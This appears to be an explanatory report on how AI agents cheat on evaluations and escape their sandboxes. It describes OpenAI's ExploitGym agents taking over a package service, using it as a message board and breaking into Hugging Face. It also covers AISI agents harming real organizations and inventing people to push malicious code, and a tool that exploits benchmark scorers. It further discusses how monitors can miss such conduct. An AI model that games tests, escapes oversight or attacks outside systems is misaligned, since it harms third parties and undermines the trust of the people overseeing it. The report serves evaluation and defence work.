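Very long runs are also worth checking, because an agent that has used far more tokens than usual has probably run out of legitimate ways to solve the task, as Claude Opus 4.6 had in its 40-million-token BrowseComp run.

An unusually short or long run doesn't prove that an agent cheated. A capable agent may solve a task quickly, and in most long runs the agent either solves the task or fails without cheating. Run length can also miss cheating, since an agent that works for an hour and then copies the solution may use an ordinary number of tokens. It is therefore best used to choose which transcripts to read first.

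### Watching agents as they work

Most of these checks happen after the run, in time to correct a score but not to prevent a break-in, so developers also monitor agents while they work.

In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that read a model's chain of thought did far better than monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs. Models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. This is encouraging, because OpenAI's agents were more likely to join the ExploitGym message board at high reasoning effort. OpenAI rates most leading reasoning models as fairly easy to monitor, but not perfectly so.

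OpenAI found that the July agents were very explicit in their reasoning when they tried to deceive the scorer. Other agents write less about what they are doing, and those in Kouremetis and colleagues' strictest test seldom mentioned the rule they were breaking. A monitor that flags only explicit admissions of rule-breaking would miss most such cases, so it has to check the agent's actions as well.

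Other monitors watch the computers a model runs on, rather than the model itself, for signs of an intrusion, such as strange network traffic or new administrator accounts. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's computer security monitoring raised the alarm. The company already monitored chains of thought, but mainly where its staff used models for coding, and less in research and testing.

### Three alerts at OpenAI

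OpenAI's security monitoring led to three alerts about its ExploitGym agents, two of them before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Alert | What happened | What responders concluded | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Agents scanned OpenAI's research network | ExploitGym agents were using the shared package service as a message board and a way into the network | Advised that the run did not have to stop |
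| July 5 | The package service had failed the night before, under heavy use by agents | Somebody had gained administrator-level control of the service | Took the service offline, canceled the agents' credentials and restricted what agents could do on it |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool detected unusual account activity linked to the package service | An ExploitGym run was responsible, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face | Stopped the ExploitGym runs and investigated further |

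The first alert was accurate, and the responders identified the cause correctly. Their mistake was to let the run continue. Agents had gained administrator access to the package service the day before and kept it until July 5.

After the second alert, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found, reported a previously unknown flaw to the software's maker, and rebuilt the service. It resumed its hacking tests on July 7. OpenAI seems to have treated the takeover as a fault in one service, which it had now repaired. The repairs would have been a reasonable response to an ordinary security flaw, but they did not change the agents' goal of passing their tests, which had led them to look for a weakness. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet by another route.

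OpenAI had the most important warning sign six weeks before the break-in, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board when testing resumed, or did not understand its importance. OpenAI's responders had described the board on June 27, and in late May an internal team had seen an agent use a similar board and get onto the internet without permission.

The third alert came six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. Later agents that were breaking into OpenAI's own systems triggered it, not the attack itself. During the cleanup, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and it shut down 311 storage areas that they had used for messages.

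### Would the new monitoring have worked?

OpenAI has since extended chain-of-thought monitoring to training and testing of its leading models. It says if this system had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI made this claim after studying the incident and expanding the monitoring in response, so it already knew what the monitors needed to catch. The claim is still plausible, because the agents had been openly discussing ways to cheat since the evening of July 8 and first got internal files from Hugging Face early on July 11. A monitor reading their reasoning would have had more than a day to notice before OpenAI's deadline passed. It is much less clear how well the system would do against a kind of misbehavior that OpenAI has not seen.

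Paging someone also doesn't guarantee that the agents will be stopped. On June 27 an alert reached the right people, and they let the run continue. OpenAI's new response rules may therefore matter more than its new monitors. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The June responders had already confirmed the activity was real, so under this rule they would have been expected to pause the run.

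OpenAI's August report gives no false alarm rate for the new system, and that rate could determine whether the rule stays in use. If monitors wrongly flagged 2% of 20,000 agents, staff would have to deal with 400 false alarms and might start dismissing alarms.

Several layers of checks can keep this number down. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before any human response: activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity), a reviewer model, an investigating agent, and a further automated investigation. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current activity, and has people try to defeat the monitoring. Simulated attacks can be better evidence than a replay of what happened in July, provided the people who design them did not also tune the monitors.

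Monitoring in general may catch an action only after the agent has finished it, and stopping the agent then does not undo what it has done, as OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains.

### What to do with a confirmed case

Once people confirm that an agent cheated, the evaluator has to decide what to do with the score. CAISI suggests that evaluators discard the affected runs if cheating is rare. If it is common, they can build a judge into the scoring that automatically fails any run that breaks the rules, as ExploitGym does.

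Discarding runs where the agent cheated can make it look more capable than it is. Agents tend to cheat on tasks they can't do, so removing those runs also removes many likely failures. For example, METR estimated a far longer time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol when it excluded cheating runs than when it counted them as failures.

Evaluators usually either mark the answer wrong or run the task again without the leak. Anthropic did both with BrowseComp, depending on the set-up. It might be better to decide based on when the agent cheated. If it came across a leaked answer early in the run, it never had a fair chance to solve the task and should get a clean re-run. If it went looking for the answer key after hundreds of failed searches, it had already tried honestly and failed, so marking the answer wrong is more accurate. By this rule, Anthropic should have marked the longest decryption run wrong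 instead of including it in the re-runs, which would have changed the score by at most 0.08 points.

The evaluator has to close the leak before a re-run, or the agent may find it again. Anthropic updated its blocklist before its re-run. The evaluator should also check the other models in the comparison for the same leak, because correcting only one model's score makes the ranking less fair.

The last step is to publish the correction. Anthropic added dated notes to the front of its system cards, giving the old and new scores, the number of answers flagged and what it had done about them. Readers could then see how much the cheating had affected the scores.

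Published transcripts also let outsiders check results and compare test setups. The SWE-bench project keeps transcripts of its leaderboard entries, so when users discovered that agents could read later fixes in the repository history, they could check which earlier results were affected. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they had been running SWE-bench Verified without internet access, which CAISI had been allowing.

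## Can a test keep its answers out of reach?

Evaluators can also remove opportunities to cheat before a run starts, but how many they can remove depends on where the answers come from. In a hacking test, the evaluator makes up the flag, so nobody else needs a copy, whereas the answers in a web research test are facts that other people have already published.

### Separating the agent from the scorer

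The basic precaution is to keep the answer key and the scorer on a machine the agent can't reach, and to move the submission there after the run ends. This is easy for the question about Anton Reisz, since the submission is only a name. It is harder in a coding test, because the scorer has to run the agent's program. The evaluator then needs a disposable environment for the program and a record of its results that the program can't alter. These measures take extra engineering and computing, and several leading benchmarks were built without them.

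*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes a program that a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built to exploit eight well-known agent benchmarks. Without solving a single task, the program scored 100% or very close to it on six of them, about 98% on GAIA, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests how well agents use a desktop computer.

In a separate study, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), the same group, Wang, Li and colleagues, audited ten benchmarks with BenchJack, a tool that has a coding agent study a benchmark's code, list its weaknesses and write a program to exploit them. The program had to run the benchmark in the normal way, using only information and actions available to a model under test. It could pass nearly every task on nine of the benchmarks, and under 90% on the tenth, AgentBench. OSWorld was among the nine, so its 73%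 in the first audit probably reflects the limits of the earlier program rather than a sounder design in OSWorld.

The table shows the main faults behind these results. Four of the benchmarks had two each.

| Main fault | Benchmarks out of ten |
|---|---|
| The agent and the scorer share an environment | 4 |
| The scorer trusts results that the agent can influence | 4 |
| The agent can reach the answers | 2 |
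| The scorer runs material from the agent as code | 2 |
| The scorer accepts text that matches only loosely | 1 |
| The scoring rule checks something easier than the task | 1 |

BenchJack also found judge models whose scores an agent's text could influence, and agents with more permissions than they needed, but neither was the main fault on any benchmark. It counted 219 flaws, most of which affected a single task or the whole benchmark. Exposed answers were a main fault on only two of the ten benchmarks, so hiding the answer key better would not have protected the other eight.

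These scores show how easily the tests can be exploited, not how often ordinary models cheat, because the researchers told BenchJack to look for exploits. On SWE-bench Verified, its program could pass almost every task without solving it, but CAISI found that agents had passed by cheating in only about 0.3% of its logs on the same benchmark. Still, BenchJack ran on Claude Code, a commercial coding agent. This means a widely available agent could already find and use these faults when asked, and evaluators were relying on other agents not to try.

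The researchers also had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, that share was below 10% on all four, and zero on OSWorld and WebArena, a test of website use. These four had kept the agent well isolated from the start, with fixed scoring rules and strict formats for results. On benchmarks where the agent and the scorer ran together, the repairs were easy to bypass, and Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that those benchmarks need a redesign. Even on the benchmarks that reached zero, another attacker might find faults that BenchJack missed, because Claude Code both attacked and repaired the benchmarks.

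### Answers that nobody can look up

The ExploitGym agents could reconstruct their flags without finding them. OpenAI writes that the method was easy to work out from the benchmark's public code. Using a random flag for each run removes this problem. A flag of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so even a billion guesses would have almost no chance of hitting it. The evaluator only has to put a new flag on each target machine and give the scorer a copy. But a random flag doesn't show which flaw the agent used, so ExploitGym would still need its judge.

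Engineering tests can also use fresh data. *OWE-Bench* mentions private seeds, numbers a program uses to generate test data, and counts an attempt to recover them as an exploit. Fresh data makes memorized results useless, but one set may be harder than another, which makes scores less comparable between runs.

A test of facts cannot change its answers for each run. If a BrowseComp question and its answer are online, the only lasting remedy is to write a new question and keep it private. Writing good questions is slow, so private sets tend to be small, which makes their scores less precise. For a model that gets half the questions right, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 questions and under 3 points with BrowseComp's 1,266.

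Keeping a test private also prevents outsiders from finding its mistakes. Outsiders found the leak in SWE-bench Verified because they could examine the benchmark. Private questions can still leak when an agent with web access types parts of them into search engines, so evaluators have to replace some questions from time to time.

### Giving agents less reason to look

Since impossible tasks encourage agents to look for a workaround, evaluators should check that each task can be solved. The best proof is a reference solution that works in the agent's environment, but the hardest tasks may not have one. OpenAI could have dropped the 198 ExploitGym tasks that none of its models had solved, but then it couldn't have found out whether a new model could solve them. A reasonable compromise is to put tasks without a proven solution in a separate set, with tighter isolation and a way for the agent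 to stop.

Agents also need some credit for stopping, but too much would encourage them to give up. Suppose a pass earns 1 point, a correct report that a task is impossible earns c, and a wrong report earns nothing. An agent thinks the task is impossible with probability p, and expects to solve it with probability s if it is possible. Working on earns (1 − p)s on average and reporting earns pc, so reporting pays when:

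p > s/(s + c)

If s is 0.2 and a correct report earns as much as a pass, reporting gives the agent a higher expected score once it sees more than a 17% chance that the task is impossible. It would then abandon many hard tasks it might have solved. If a correct report earns only 0.2 points, the threshold rises to 50%. The evaluator also has to know which tasks are impossible, and it doesn't know this for unproven ones. A benchmark can avoid part of this problem by publishing the number of reports separately from the score. In training, where the points become rewards, developers have to choose a value for c.

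Stating clearly which sources an agent may use takes little effort. NIST judges cheating by the evaluator's intent, so the evaluator has to decide, for example, whether an agent may read a project's documentation, copy a published method or download a newer version of the program. *OWE-Bench* allows agents to reuse public methods and code. Its audit also lists eleven borderline cases that were not counted as exploits, so readers who disagree can recount. However, the prompt experiments showed that some agents break even explicit rules.

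A token limit leaves an agent less time after honest work stops helping, but it can also end honest work too soon. In the simple model of leftover time, cutting the budget from 40 million tokens to 10 million lowers the chance that an agent finds a route to the answer key on the impossible task from 33% to 9.5%. It also lowers the chance of solving the hard task honestly from 76% to 38%. Honest success on the easier task hardly changes (98% to 97%). A tight limit therefore suits tests of routine work much better than tests of a model's best performance.

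### What changed after the 2026 incidents

OpenAI had tested the ExploitGym sandbox before the July break-in, but the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws in the shared package service. OpenAI has since begun moving code written by models into more isolated sandboxes. It has also added network controls meant to prevent one compromised service alone from giving access to the internet or other internal networks, and is investing in automated attacks by its own models to test these boundaries continuously. In response to the break-in, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August.

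In another case, the models already had internet access. OpenAI (2026) reported that the security testing company Irregular had told it on July 29, the week before the report, that a configuration mistake had connected Irregular's hacking tests to the public internet. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access. One test's fictional target had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real site, mistaking it for part of the exercise. This model was not looking for an answer key, but an agent looking for one could have used the same connection.

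Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar break-ins by Claude models, all in misconfigured tests built by one partner. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the earliest incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. Checking the internet connection before each test would have been far easier than searching the transcripts afterward.

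AISI staff had deliberately connected the agents to the internet to give them what a capable human attacker would have, including downloadable tools, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. They had also turned off the models' hacking filters. In 10 of 122 runs in late July, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for the code's approval, but a human maintainer refused.

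Of the ten runs, nine came from the 43 that used Claude Mythos 5 and one from the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are hard to compare because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. As with the ExploitGym message board, separate sandboxes did not isolate agents that could all reach the same outside service.

Faulty instructions led some of AISI's agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. Others had everything they needed to solve the task as intended and still went outside its limits, so proving that tasks are solvable does not remove the risk. Open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests, and staff must now justify it, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI is also building finer network controls and adding checks that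 each task can be solved as intended.

On August 31, Anthropic published similar rules for organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks them to block every outside connection except the one to the model, and to verify this before every evaluation. Before the real test, they should have the model try to escape under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. They should also confirm that every task is solvable in principle. Anthropic considers exceptions for internet access case by case, depending on whether the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond what is allowed.

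The rules also tell evaluators to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies when a configuration mistake leaves the sandbox connected to the internet. An agent that was told it has no access may instead conclude that the websites it sees are simulated. Anthropic thinks this may have happened in its own incidents.

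In October, Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This went further than the August rules, which concerned hacking tests and left room for exceptions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach protected data, or ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw. Anthropic cut access even though it judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact. Without live access, its staff can't run a test like BrowseComp in its usual form.

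### Isolation against realism

The right measures depend on what a test is for.

| Type of test | What the agent needs | Suitable measures | What they leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | Web pages | Private questions, blocked leaks, a tool that can only read pages | Leaks that nobody has found yet |
| Fixing bugs in public software | The code as it stood before the fix | No later history, no internet, a separate scorer | Fixes that the model memorized in training |
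| Hacking at full ability | A large budget and no filters | A sealed sandbox, tools installed in advance, random flags, live monitoring | What an attacker would gain from the internet |
| Willingness to cheat | A shortcut it could take | A sealed sandbox, a planted shortcut, a way to report problems | Shortcuts that the evaluator did not plant |

For web research, evaluators can replace the live web with a saved collection of pages. This lets them remove pages that reveal answers, give every model the same material and keep agents away from real websites. But somebody has to check that each question can still be answered from the collection, and the results are a weaker guide to how an agent would handle the live web, where pages change and sites fail to load. A saved collection is better for comparing models, but evaluators who want to know how well one model will serve its users are better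 off with a smaller live test.

Withholding other tools has a drawback too. If Claude Opus 4.6 had been unable to run code, it would probably not have decrypted the BrowseComp answers, but the evaluator would have been measuring a weaker agent.

To measure an agent's maximum hacking ability, evaluators need to turn off filters and grant a large budget, but they can do both without connecting the agent to the internet. If they leave the filters on or stop the agent early, a low score may only reflect those limits, and a developer could release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. Evaluators can install the usual tools and documentation in the sandbox beforehand, which would have met AISI's need for downloads in most cases. Giving the agent more freedom in other ways also makes cheating more dangerous, which strengthens the reason to seal the sandbox.

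A sealed test still underestimates what an attacker who can look things up could do. To measure the gap, evaluators could run a few of the same tasks with internet access, under monitors that can stop the agent. Suppose the agent passes 40% of these tasks in the sealed sandbox and 50% with access. Some of the ten-point gain may come from answers it found online, so the evaluator has to read the transcripts from the runs with access before counting the gain as skill. If even a supervised connection is too risky, developers should treat the sealed score as a minimum and choose safeguards for a somewhat more capable model.
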